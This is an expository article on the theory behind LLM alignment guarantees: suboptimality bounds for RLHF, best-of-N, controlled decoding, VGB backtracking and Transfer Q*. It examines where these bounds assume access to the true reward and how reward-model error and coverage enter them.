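# Theoretical guarantees in alignment papers that assume access to the true reward

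## What a suboptimality bound claims and where the true reward enters it

After training a language model on large amounts of text, developers align it by bringing its responses closer to what people want. The most common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second model on these choices to score responses, then adjust the language model until its responses score well. Other methods leave the language model unchanged and use the scores to pick among several responses when a user asks something.

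Researchers have proved suboptimality bounds for many alignment methods. These theorems cap how much worse the finished model can be than some ideal model, as measured by the true reward, a function that scores every response by its actual quality. For most of what people ask of a language model, nobody has this function. Some theorems remain valid without access to it because they use the true reward only to define success. Others hold only if the developer already has the true reward, which few developers ever do.

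### Policies, rewards and preferences

In this theory, a language model is a policy π that assigns a probability π(y | x) to each possible response y to a prompt x. The true reward r*(x, y) is a number that measures how good y is as a response to x. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) mentions three things this reward can represent: agreement with human preference, success with a proof checker, and success on a suite of unit tests. A computer can calculate the last two, but developers have to infer human preference from what people choose.

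*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives an example in which a person asks who the president of South Africa is. One model replies "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and recommends checking a recent source. The person prefers the second reply. That choice is the only data collected, and it doesn't show how much better the second reply was or how good it was on an absolute scale.

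The Bradley-Terry model turns such choices into evidence about r*. It assumes that the chance of somebody preferring y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r*(x, y₁) − r*(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Developers then fit a proxy reward r̂, usually a neural network with a single number as its output, by looking for the r̂ under which the recorded choices are most probable. An algorithm works with r̂. The reward behind the labels stays out of reach, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, acknowledge when they introduce DPO, a popular method that trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. (Whether one such function lies behind people's choices at all is open to doubt, but the theorems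 take it for granted.)

Comparisons cannot determine the level of the reward, because preference probabilities depend only on reward differences. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to one prompt leaves every preference probability unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues show that it also leaves the best policy under the usual training objective unchanged, so the ambiguity is harmless for training, but it complicates measuring how wrong r̂ is.

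### The KL-regularised objective

Maximising r̂ alone is risky. The policy may drift far from the model it started as and, as Liu and colleagues explain, exploit weaknesses in the reward model without getting any better. RLHF methods therefore usually charge the policy for moving away from a reference model π_ref, normally the model as it stood before this stage. For a reward r they maximise

E_π[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

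Here E_π is the average over prompts and over responses from π. The KL divergence is the average, under π, of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)), measured in nats, and β is the penalty per nat.

This problem has an exact solution if π may be any distribution whatever:

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The optimal policy π_r assigns each response its reference probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and divided by Z(x), the sum of these products over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this formula for r gives r = β log(π_r/π_ref) + β log Z(x). Substituting this into the objective gives the average of β log Z(x), which does not depend on π, minus β · KL(π ‖ π_r). The KL term is zero when π equals π_r and positive otherwise, so any other policy falls short of the maximum by exactly β · KL(π ‖ π_r).

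Suppose the reference model gives a dull reply with probability 0.9 and a good one with probability 0.1, and their rewards are 0 and 1. At β = 0.5, the good reply's weight rises by a factor of e², about 7.4, and its probability after normalisation is 0.45. At β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000 and the probability exceeds 0.999.

For a real language model, Z(x) is a sum over every possible text, so developers approximate π_r with gradient methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) instead of computing it directly. The formula can still predict the result of training on a new reward. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) do this in *PoEM* by multiplying powers of existing policies, though they warn that the algebra is exact only if each of those policies reached its own optimum. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*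 that the formula also solves the problem when KL divergence has a fixed limit instead of a penalty. Varying β therefore traces the highest expected reward that any method can reach at each KL divergence from the reference model.

All of this holds for any reward, which causes much of the confusion in reading these papers. The formula gives the ideal policy for that β when the reward is r*, but with r̂ it gives the policy a perfect optimiser would produce from the scores developers actually have. The two policies can differ greatly because errors in r̂ appear in an exponent. At β = 0.1, for example, overrating a response by 0.3 multiplies its weight by e³, or about 20. Monteiro Paes and colleagues, who use separate symbols for the two rewards, find that the loss from aligning to the proxy grows exponentially with the reward error and with 1/β.

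### The gap and the comparator

Write J(π) for the expected true reward of a policy, E_π[r*(x, y)]. If a method produces the policy π̂, its suboptimality gap, or regret, is

J(π*) − J(π̂)

where π* is the comparator, the policy against which the theorem measures. A suboptimality bound is an upper limit on this difference.

The choice of comparator changes what a suboptimality bound claims. In the two-reply example, the exact solution at β = 0.5 has an expected reward of 0.45. Its gap is 0.55 against a comparator that always gives the good reply, but zero against the best policy for the KL-regularised objective, since it is that policy. Either comparator could reasonably be called "optimal", so a reader needs the definition to know which gap the theorem bounds. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) leaves the comparator open and lets the bound depend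 on it. Readers can choose their own comparator, but a more ambitious choice gives a weaker bound.

### Four ways for r* to appear

The true reward r* enters a bound most mildly when it appears only in the definition of success. In the best-of-N paper by Huang and colleagues, the algorithm's designer has samples from the reference model and scores from r̂, and r* comes in only when the analyst computes the suboptimality gap. This is fine, just as a drug trial can define success as survival at five years without anybody knowing in advance who will survive.

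A bound assumes more when the algorithm takes r* as an input. A policy-gradient method, for instance, multiplies each response's contribution to the update by its reward. If the theorem measures success with that same function, it assumes the developer can look up the true quality of any response. This is nearly true for tasks with a proof checker, but for helpfulness or honesty it is an oracle assumption, meaning that the proof uses exact values of a quantity nobody can obtain.

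The true reward can also appear in the constants of the bound. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a bound that contains the mean squared difference between r̂ and r*, and they note that preference labels typically do not reveal this quantity. The theorem is valid and shows how errors grow, but no one can use it to calculate a guarantee for a particular model. Sometimes the method itself also depends on the unknown constants. The best algorithm in the best-of-N paper reaches its best rate only with a regularisation strength that depends on the size of the reward error, which Huang and colleagues concede developers may not know. In practice, developers would have to tune the regularisation strength.

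The hardest case to spot is a paper that trains on r̂ and then measures success with r̂ under a name that suggests r*. *Transfer Q Star* (2024), a paper on steering a model's choice of words while it writes, describes its reward r as a model fitted to human preferences, and the suboptimality gap in its main theorem uses the same r. Such a proof can be correct, but the theorem concerns the score from a reward model, and anyone who reads it as a statement about human preferences is adding the premise r̂ = r*. Counting the reward symbols is a quick check. A paper with only one either assumes that the reward is known or makes no claim about the difference between r̂ and r*.

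### Splitting the gap into three

What the premise r̂ = r* buys becomes plain once the gap is in pieces. Let Ĵ(π) be the expected proxy reward of a policy. Adding and subtracting Ĵ(π*) and Ĵ(π̂) gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

This identity holds without any assumptions. The first bracket is the amount by which r̂ underrates the comparator's responses. The second is the optimisation shortfall, the amount by which the method's policy scores below the comparator on r̂. The third is the amount by which r̂ overrates the method's responses.

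Suppose the comparator always gives response A, with a true reward of 0.9 and a proxy reward of 0.8, while the method always gives response B, with a true reward of 0.5 and a proxy reward of 0.85. The underrating is 0.1, the shortfall is −0.05 (the method beats the comparator on the proxy) and the overrating is 0.35. They add up to 0.4, which is the gap in true reward, 0.9 − 0.5. Nearly all of that gap comes from the proxy overrating B.

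The split comes from offline reinforcement learning, the study of learning from a fixed body of data, where *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) proves it for decisions over many steps. The paper calls the underrating "intrinsic uncertainty" and the overrating "spurious correlation". The overrating is hard to control because the method's choice of output is correlated with the errors in r̂. The comparator does not depend on the data, so if the errors average out to zero for each response, they also average out for the comparator. But the method chooses its output for its high score, and a high score is partly a sign of a positive error. For example, suppose 100 responses all have a true value of zero, and each score has an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution. The highest score will be about 2.5 on average, and all of it is error.

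Other papers divide the gap differently. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) separates concentration, optimisation and generalisation errors, and defines generalisation error as the difference between a policy's measured performance on the training set and its true expected performance. Terms with similar names may therefore refer to different quantities in different papers.

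If r̂ = r*, the underrating and the overrating are both zero, and only the optimisation shortfall is left. A theorem that assumes this leaves out the two ways a wrong reward model causes harm, though it can still be correct, difficult to prove and useful.

### Coverage, and a bound that excludes nothing

To put the two missing terms back, one needs a limit on each. For the underrating the standard limit has two ingredients. One is ε, the root-mean-square error of r̂ on responses from the reference model:

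ε² = E_ref[(r̂(x, y) − r*(x, y))²]

The other is coverage, which measures how much probability the reference model gives to the responses that the comparator would produce. The usual coefficient is the expected squared density ratio:

C = E_ref[(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))²]

C equals 1 when the comparator is the reference model and grows as the comparator diverges from it, so a large C means poor coverage. Suppose the comparator produces only the reference model's good responses, in their original proportions. If these make up a share p of the reference model's output for every prompt, then C is 1/p.

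The bound follows by rewriting an average over the comparator's responses as a weighted average over reference responses and then applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality:

J(π*) − Ĵ(π*) = E_ref[(π*/π_ref) · (r* − r̂)] ≤ √C · ε

Tang and colleagues prove the same inequality for the policy that comes out of training and describe coverage as an amplification factor for reward error. (Their coefficient is already the square root, so their bound has no root sign over it.)

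Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, with ε = 0.1 and C = 100. An average error of a tenth of the scale seems reasonably small, and C = 100 means that the reference model produces the right kind of response once in a hundred tries, which is plausible for a difficult prompt. The bound is then √100 × 0.1 = 1. It is vacuous, because the gap between two policies can never exceed 1 on this scale.

The inequality is tight. Suppose one response has a true reward of 1 and a reference probability of 0.01, every other response has a true reward of 0, and r̂ is 0 for all of them. The reward model is wrong about only one response and its root-mean-square error is exactly 0.1, but the underrating of a comparator that always gives that response is exactly 1. More generally, the best-of-N paper proves that no method can guarantee a gap below a quarter of √C · ε in the worst case, once C is at least 16. With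 these numbers, that floor is 0.25. To bring the bound itself down to 0.1 at the same coverage, ε would have to fall to 0.01.

By Jensen's inequality, the coverage C is at least exp(KL(π* ‖ π_ref)). Any comparator 4.6 nats or more from the reference model therefore has a C of at least about 100, and at ε = 0.1 the bound then guarantees nothing. A small KL divergence does not ensure a small C, because a few rare responses with enormous density ratios can make C large while adding little to the KL divergence, which depends on the logarithm of those ratios. This is one way to see why Huang and colleagues, in their 2024 paper, regard a KL penalty as too weak to prevent training from exploiting errors in r̂. They add a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which is proportional to C − 1.

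The same inequality bounds the overrating, with the coverage of π̂ in place of the comparator's. The coverage of π̂ can be much worse, because training may lead π̂ to favor responses that the reference model rarely produces. Methods that take no precautions against this typically have guarantees that depend on the worst coverage of any policy they might have produced. If a method penalizes responses that the data cover poorly, its guarantee can depend on the comparator's coverage alone.

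Adding a constant to r̂ can change ε even though it does no harm. If r̂ is r* plus 0.3 everywhere, ε is 0.3, but the underrating of −0.3 and the overrating of +0.3 cancel. Bradley-Terry data cannot determine such constants, so ε has no definite value until someone sets the level of the reward for each prompt, and a careless choice makes the bound look worse than necessary. Huang and colleagues accept that their measure of reward error may be conservative. Theorems that derive ε from the number of comparisons set the level by convention. They usually also assume realizability, meaning that r* belongs to the class of functions among which the developers search for r̂.

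### Why theorists assume it anyway

Careful researchers assume r̂ = r*, even though this removes so much, for the same reason a physicist starts with a frictionless plane. When there are several sources of error, a bad result has several possible explanations. Removing all but one source shows what effect the remaining one can have.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, study REINFORCE, the simple policy-gradient algorithm from which PPO descends, using the same reward for training and for judging success. To isolate the effect of coverage, they use exact gradients instead of the noisy estimates used in real training. They construct a case with one prompt and a starting model that gives the best response with probability at least 1/6. REINFORCE can still drive that probability almost to zero while the expected reward keeps rising, and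 then need exponentially many steps to recover. The optimisation itself causes this failure, since there is no separate reward model to be wrong and no sampling noise.

Assuming access to the true reward strengthens a negative result of this kind. If an algorithm fails even with the true reward, reward error isn't needed to explain the failure, and a less accurate reward is unlikely to fix it. The same assumption weakens a positive result. The same paper proves that regularly resetting the reference model to the latest policy avoids the collapse, at least for a simplified class of policies. That proof covers only the optimisation shortfall, so a developer with a learned reward still faces the losses from underrating and overrating.

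A good reward model does not by itself eliminate the shortfall. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that a reward model that ranks every pair of responses correctly can still make training arbitrarily slow if it gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy is likely to produce. In their experiments, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a proxy sometimes gave better results than training on the ground truth reward because the proxy spread the scores further apart. They acknowledge simplifying the analysis by assuming exact gradients throughout and, for some theorems, policies with a separate adjustable number for every response.

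Some recent work does not assume that the reward is known. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) studies which classes of reward function can be learned from preference data alone, well enough to pick a good response from several candidates generated by the reference model.

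## Controlled decoding and the exact value function

A language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Decoding-time alignment leaves the model's weights frozen and changes these probabilities during writing. If y is the response so far and yz is the same text with token z added, the steered model uses

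π(z | x, y) ∝ π_ref(z | x, y) · exp(V(x, yz)/β)

Here V is a value function, which scores an unfinished response by how well it should turn out. This expression has the same form as the exact solution for whole responses, but its normaliser sums over the tokens in a vocabulary instead of over every possible text, so a computer can evaluate it at each step if V is known. V is hard to obtain because the reward scores only finished responses and does not directly give the value of an unfinished one.

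### The tokenwise objective

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, gave this recipe a proof. They define the value of an unfinished response as the average reward it would earn if the reference model wrote the rest:

V_avg(x, y) = E_ref[r(x, full response) | y]

At each point, their method looks for the next-token distribution π that maximises

E_{z∼π}[V_avg(x, yz)] − V_avg(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

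The first two terms are the expected gain in value from choosing the next token with π instead of π_ref, and the KL divergence covers that one token only. (The paper multiplies the gain by λ, which is 1/β, instead of multiplying the penalty by β. The solution is the same.)

The proof is the same as for whole responses, but applied to a single token. The objective equals −β · KL(π ‖ q) plus a term that does not depend on π, where q is the reference distribution reweighted by exp(V_avg/β) and normalised. The unique best choice of π is therefore q.

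The abstract describes the method as "provably sampling from a solution to the RL objective", which is correct for the objective above if V_avg is exact. As with rewards, an error in V_avg cancels if it is the same for all candidate tokens at a given point, but the differences between candidates must be right at every point the model reaches. In the paper's experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness, r was itself a learned reward, so even an exact V_avg would have averaged a proxy rather than the true reward.

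The objective also covers only the choice of one token, assuming that the unsteered reference model will write everything after it. Mudgal and colleagues note that this is more restrictive than the whole-response objective used in RLHF and DPO.

### Three values for the same unfinished response

To find the value function that the whole-response objective calls for, take its optimal policy π_r and add up the probabilities of all the responses that begin with yz. The result is the steering formula with a different V:

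V_soft(x, y) = β · log E_ref[exp(r(x, full response)/β) | y]

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) starts from this soft value and distinguishes it from a third function, V_max, the highest reward that any completion could receive. V_max is the usual optimal value function in reinforcement learning when each token is an action and there is no KL penalty.

Suppose token a leads to a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 and a reward of 0 otherwise, while token b always leads to a reward of 0.2. The reference model gives each token probability 0.5, and β is 0.1.

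| Value function | Value of a | Value of b | Steered probability of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.10 | 0.20 | 27% |
| Soft | 0.77 | 0.20 | 99.7% |
| Maximum | 1.00 | 0.20 | 99.97% |

The average favours b and the other two favour a. The average would be the right guide if the reference model generated the rest of the response, but controlled decoding steers the later tokens too. If the token after a determines whether a earns a high reward, the same reweighting raises the probability of the good continuation from 0.1 to 0.9996. Even with an exact V_avg, and so no estimation error, controlled decoding mostly avoids a. Its expected reward is 0.415, compared with 0.997 using the soft value, and it scores 0.36 lower on the KL-regularised objective for whole responses.

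How much the choice matters depends on β. The soft value approaches the average as β grows and the maximum as β shrinks, and in this example it is higher for a than for b whenever β is below about 0.66. The maximum is also flawed because it ignores how unlikely the best completion is. If a led to a reward of 1 only once in a billion tries, its V_max would still be 1, but its soft value would be about 0.000002, far below b's. *Transfer Q Star* instead averages over completions from an already aligned model.

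For mathematics and code, the target is often the reference model's own distribution restricted to correct answers, so each response gets a weight of 1 or 0 instead of exp(r/β). The right token weight is then the chance of success, which is V_avg without an exponential. The same learned function can therefore be exact for this target but wrong for the one weighted by exp(r/β).

### Training the prefix scorer

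V_avg has the practical advantage that ordinary regression can estimate it. Mudgal and colleagues train a network, the prefix scorer, in two ways. In CD-FUDGE, which adapts an earlier method called FUDGE, the reference model writes complete responses, the reward model scores them, and the scorer learns to predict the final score from every prefix. Each score is a noisy measurement of V_avg, but the errors average out over many responses. In CD-Q, the scorer's target at each prefix is its own prediction one token later, averaged over the reference model's next-token probabilities, except at the end of the response, where the target is the actual reward. CD-Q can learn from stored responses, whereas CD-FUDGE needs fresh ones from the reference model.

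"Controlled Decoding from Language Models" proves that gradient descent on the CD-FUDGE loss converges to the same solution as regression on the exact V_avg. The proof assumes bounded gradients, a Lipschitz loss (one whose slope is bounded) and the Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality, which implies that the gradient is zero only at a global minimum. Nobody has shown that large neural networks meet the last condition in general. Even if they do, the solution is the best fit the network can represent, which equals V_avg only if the network can represent V_avg exactly (realizability). That fit is also best only on average over text from the reference model, and a steered model is meant to write different text.

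Tests on held-out human comparisons give direct evidence that the trained scorers were far from exact. A perfect prefix scorer would agree with the reward model on a complete response, because there is nothing left to predict. The reward model picked the preferred response 71% of the time, but both scorers picked it only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Mudgal and colleagues call this test a sanity check, necessary but not sufficient for a reliable scorer, and suspect that noise in the training data lowered the scorers' accuracy.

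The steering results follow the same pattern. When the reward was response length, which a program can count, tokenwise steering gained more reward for a given KL divergence than DPO and a related method, IPO. With the learned reward for helpfulness and harmlessness, it improved little on the baselines. A blockwise variant worked better there. It samples several continuations of, say, 32 tokens, keeps the one with the highest prefix score and repeats, which amounts to best-of-N sampling one block at a time. It beat the training-based baselines by a wide margin but didn't match best-of-N on complete responses. The optimality theorem for tokenwise steering does not cover the blockwise variant.

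### Reward models applied to half-written responses

Some methods skip the prefix scorer and apply an ordinary reward model to the unfinished text. ARGS (Khanov and colleagues, 2024) does this at every token. In *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove that Bradley-Terry training on complete responses does not constrain the scores of partial ones. They write the score of a response as a sum of contributions from its tokens. Training fixes the total but not how it is divided among the tokens, so a reward model could fit the data perfectly while giving every unfinished response a score of zero and putting the whole reward on the last token. Steering with such a model would change nothing until the last token.

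The theorem shows only what the training loss permits, and a real network might still give sensible scores to partial text. Rashid's doctoral thesis, *Efficient Inference-time Control and Alignment* (2026), reports a small test of this. Two people compared 40 pairs of summaries, ten at each of four lengths, and said which summary in each pair looked more promising. Excluding ties, the reward model's preference matched theirs 80% of the time for complete summaries, but only 50% for summaries cut at a quarter of their length, 43% at half and 50% at three quarters. Ten pairs per length are too few to be conclusive, but the scores for partial summaries look no better than chance.

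Rashid and colleagues propose a fix, PARGS, which also trains the reward model on prefixes. If people preferred one response to another, PARGS assumes that each prefix of the preferred response is also better than the matching prefix of the rejected one. To test this assumption, they cut rejected summaries at a quarter or half of their length, had the reference model complete each three times, and again used a reward model to score the results. The preferred summary outscored all three completions in 62% and 60% of cases, respectively. If all four summaries were equally good, it would do so 25% of the time.

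Rashid and colleagues then compared the methods by the average score a separate reward model gave their complete responses. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts (TL;DR), responding in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues (HH), and following the general instructions in the UltraFeedback dataset.

| Method | TL;DR | HH | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, top-k sampling | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
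| Controlled decoding (CD-FUDGE) | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.04 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| PARGS | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| DPO | 0.81 | −0.79 | −0.57 |
| Best of 10 | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |

PARGS scores highest of the three steering methods on every task, but on the dialogues its leads over ARGS and controlled decoding are not statistically significant (p = 0.46 and p = 0.20). ARGS also does better than the theorem might suggest, so its partial scores must contain some information.

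PARGS does not recover the optimal policy for whole responses either. Rashid and colleagues prove that its token probabilities are proportional to a ratio of two different RLHF policies, one for prefixes of the current length and one for prefixes one token shorter. Computing the exact probabilities would require the soft value, which sums over every possible completion. With unlimited data, the difference between two PARGS scores determines the odds that a response with one opening beats a response with the other, averaged over the continuations in the preference data. Those continuations may differ from what the reference model or the steered model would write.

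Rashid shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the best response A beats B, and B beats C and D, which are poor responses that start with the same words as A. In the data, that shared opening wins once against B's opening and loses twice, so PARGS gives it the lower score and steers away from the best response. As in the two-token example, averaging hides a good branch among bad ones. His later method, FaRMA, trains the model to score any opening that can lead to an optimal response at least as high as every other opening. That ordering resembles V_max and carries the same risk of steering toward completions the model is unlikely to generate. FaRMA is also much faster because it scores all possible next tokens at once. It cut average generation time on the summaries from 19.4 seconds to 2.99.

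### How small errors add up

Suppose a developer uses the soft value, which is the right one for the objective, and has an estimate V̂ that is never off by more than η. Each weight exp(V̂/β) is then wrong by a factor of at most e^(η/β) in either direction, and so is the normaliser, so each token's probability is wrong by a factor of at most e^(2η/β). A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so for T tokens it is wrong by a factor of at most e^(2Tη/β). With η = 0.01 and β = 0.1, this bound is 1.22 for one token and about 485 million for a hundred.

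This is the extreme for a single response, and the average over responses is much milder. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded quantities, limits the KL divergence between the steered and the ideal distribution at one token to η²/(2β²). KL divergences add up along the response, and the loss on the regularised objective is β times their total:

loss ≤ T · η²/(2β)

With the same numbers, the limit is 0.05 for 100 tokens and 0.5 for 1,000. An error of 0.05 instead of 0.01 raises the limit for 100 tokens to 1.25. If rewards run from 0 to 1, that limit guarantees nothing, because using the reference model unchanged would lose at most 1.

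An example from Rohatgi and colleagues comes close to this limit. Each token is 0 or 1, the reference model picks either with equal probability, and the reward is the share of ones. With 100 tokens and β = 0.01, the ideal policy picks 1 with probability 0.73. If the estimated value lags by one token, it reflects every choice except the current one. It never differs from the soft value by more than 0.0062, but it gives both candidates the same score, so the steered model behaves exactly like the reference model. Expected reward falls from 0.73 to 0.5, and the regularised loss is 0.12. After removing the part of the error that the two candidates share, the bound is 0.125.

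Errors that are consistent with one another need not accumulate in this way. Rohatgi and colleagues show that the error does not grow with length if V̂ is the exact value function of some other reward. Fitting a network to values by regression does not ensure this consistency, but a value function derived from a trained policy has it by construction.

Another response is to avoid exponential weighting. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) compares this weighting with a rule that filters candidate tokens by their estimated value, and argues that filtering is more robust to value errors under certain conditions. Its proof that filtering gives a higher expected value assumes a deliberately simple noise model in which errors push every value toward the filter's threshold.

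### Repairing the errors by backtracking

Unlike ordinary decoding, Rohatgi and colleagues' algorithm, VGB, can delete tokens it has already generated. It takes a random walk on the tree of partial responses. At each step it stays put with probability one half. Otherwise it either adds a token, with weight π_ref · V̂ for the extended text, or deletes the last token, with weight V̂ for the current text. V̂ estimates exp(V_soft/β), so the weights are the same as before, with deletion added as an option.

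The option to delete the last token makes the errors cancel. In the long run, the walk moves from a partial response to a given extension as often as it moves back, at a rate proportional to the extension's reference probability times its V̂. A finished response has only one neighbour, the same text without its last token, so its share of the walk's time depends only on its own reference probability and score. Wrong values for unfinished text change how much time the walk spends there, but not the relative frequency of finished responses. If the scores of finished responses are exact, those responses follow the ideal policy exactly.

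The guarantee requires every intermediate estimate to be within a fixed factor of the truth and the final score to be exact. The number of steps then grows with the square of the response's length and the fourth power of that factor, and the walk may need about as many restarts as the response has tokens before it stops on a finished response. The factor applies to the exponential of the soft value divided by β, so small errors in the value can greatly increase the number of steps. At β = 0.1, an error of 0.1 in the soft value is a factor of e, which multiplies the steps by 55, and an error of 0.3 multiplies them by about 160,000.

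The exact final score is the harder condition to meet in alignment. A unit test can provide it for code, but for human preferences the score comes from r̂. Backtracking corrects errors in the values of unfinished text but not errors in r̂, so the walk converges to the policy that is optimal for r̂, even where r̂ overrates responses.

A second theorem by Rohatgi and colleagues does not require the exact final score, and needs the estimates to be accurate only on average over the prefixes that the ideal policy would write. It guarantees only that, with high probability, a response drawn from the ideal policy also has a reasonable chance of being generated by VGB. For 100 tokens, estimates within a factor of 2 on average and a 10% failure rate, VGB's probability of generating the response is at least 1/192,000 of the ideal policy's. The number of steps grows with the fifth power of the response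 length, though Rohatgi and colleagues did not try to optimise this. The theorem does not imply a small loss on the regularised objective, but adding best-of-N on top of VGB can give a small gap in plain reward.

They also prove that several more natural conditions are not enough for any efficient algorithm to succeed. These include a small average ratio error over the reference model's text, a bound on the additive error of the exponentiated value, and a small mean squared error in the soft value. This is a problem for the usual training method, because regression on the reference model's completions targets conditions of this kind. The difficulty is again coverage, since the prefixes that matter most to the ideal policy may be too rare in the reference model's text to affect the average. Rohatgi and colleagues leave open when standard training meets the conditions their guarantees require.

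*Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) extends the cancellation to models that generate continuous data, where errors at intermediate stages again leave the distribution of finished outputs unchanged. If the average error under the reference model is small, the walk's long-run share of time on finished outputs shrinks no faster than one over the number of stages. This bound doesn't conflict with the finding that such errors can make efficient sampling impossible, because it describes the walk's long-run behavior.

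Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB on tasks with checkable answers, such as balanced brackets, valid Python test cases and sentences without the letter "e". On the Python test cases, VGB came closer to the right distribution of lengths than token-by-token steering did (an error of 70 against 92) and did about equally well on the other measures. The benefits mostly required extra computation. None of these experiments used a reward learned from human preferences.

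Backtracking is slow because its steps must run one after another. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a parallel alternative, sequential Monte Carlo, which extends many partial responses at once. After every token, it drops those whose estimated value has fallen and duplicates those whose value has risen. The paper also assumes an exact final reward. Its bound on the sampling error grows in proportion to response length and shrinks with the square root of the number of parallel responses. Even with perfect values and an ideal policy that never more than doubles a token's probability, guaranteeing an error of 0.1 over 100 tokens requires two million parallel responses, whereas plain token-by-token sampling with perfect values would need only one.

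Golowich and colleagues' experiments separate imitating a distribution from finding correct answers, two goals that the theory treats as one. When the task was to imitate a known distribution, less accurate values led to larger sampling errors, as predicted. On ten problems from the MATH-500 benchmark, however, a larger measured error in the values often went with more correct answers. They suspect that overconfident values are better at rejecting wrong partial solutions but also discard some right ones. Losing right solutions matters a lot for a theorem about reproducing the whole distribution of correct answers, but little to somebody who needs only one of them.

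## Transfer Q* and the optimally aligned baseline model

Controlled decoding undervalues a promising token when the reference model would usually complete the response badly. Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) address this with Transfer Q*, which has an already aligned model, called the baseline model, write the rest of the response. In their experiments, the baseline is an open model already trained with DPO. The proof of the method's suboptimality bound assumes that the baseline is the exact optimum of the KL-regularised objective, for the same reward that the bound uses to measure success. Nobody has such a model for the true reward, and even for a learned reward DPO only approximates it.

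### How the method works

At each step, the algorithm takes ten candidate tokens from the baseline π_B. The baseline completes the response after each candidate, and the target reward r scores the finished texts. The steered model π_T then chooses the next token z with probability

π_T(z | x, y) ∝ π_B(z | x, y) · exp(Q_B(x, yz)/α)

Here Q_B(x, yz) is the average reward of the baseline's completions of yz, and α sets the steering strength, as β did in controlled decoding. Q_B stands in for Q*, the usual name in reinforcement learning for the maximum value V_max described earlier.

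If the baseline is the reference model, this is exactly controlled decoding. A better baseline gives better values. In the earlier two-token example, a baseline that is optimal at β = 0.1 would almost always follow token a with the good continuation. This raises the value of a from 0.10 to 0.9996, above b's 0.20, so the steering now favours a, the right token.

All this assumes that the baseline was aligned to the target reward r, which Chakraborty and colleagues call direct transfer. For a baseline aligned to another reward r_B, they propose indirect transfer, which weights each completion by how much more likely it is under the ideal policy for r than under the baseline. The weight is proportional to exp((r − r_B)/β). At β = 0.1, a completion that scores 0.5 higher under r than under r_B gets 148 times the weight of one that scores the same under both. The correction is exact on average,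 but a few rare completions can dominate it, so it may need many samples. The suboptimality theorem covers only direct transfer.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem uses one reward r throughout, so it concerns the true quality of responses only if r = r*, as the proof below assumes. (A later analysis of methods that reweight a reference model, *Best-of-Tails* (2026), defines regret by the true reward from the start and allows for a limited number of samples.)

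The bound is

J(π*) − J(π_T) ≤ β · KL(π* ‖ π_ref) − α · h

In the paper, ρ* and ρ_sft denote the whole-response policies π* and π_ref. The comparator π* is the policy with the highest expected reward, with no penalty for leaving the reference model. β is the penalty used to train the baseline, and α is the steering parameter. The quantity h is the KL divergence between the steered model's next-token distribution and the baseline's, summed over positions in the response and averaged over text that the steered model writes. By the chain rule for KL divergence, h equals KL(π_T ‖ π_B).

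The proof compares both policies with the baseline:

J(π*) − J(π_T) = [J(π*) − J(π_B)] − [J(π_T) − J(π_B)]

We call the first difference the baseline's gap and the second the steering gain. The proof needs an upper bound on the baseline's gap and a lower bound on the steering gain.

**The baseline's gap.** By assumption, π_B maximises J(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref). No other policy can score higher on that objective, and this includes π*:

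J(π*) − β · KL(π* ‖ π_ref) ≤ J(π_B) − β · KL(π_B ‖ π_ref) ≤ J(π_B)

The baseline's KL term is never negative, so dropping it preserves the inequality. Rearranging gives J(π*) − J(π_B) ≤ β · KL(π* ‖ π_ref). This is the step that requires the baseline to be optimally aligned to the same reward that appears in J.

**The steering gain.** Suppose the steered model writes the first t tokens of a response and the baseline writes the rest. At t = 0 the baseline writes everything, and at the full length the steered model does. Each increase in t hands one more token to the steered model. At that token, the steered distribution maximises the average of Q_B minus α times the KL divergence from the baseline. The baseline's own distribution was also available, at zero KL divergence. Handing over the token must therefore raise the expected reward by at least α times the KL divergence at that position.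 Adding up all the positions gives

J(π_T) ≥ J(π_B) + α · h

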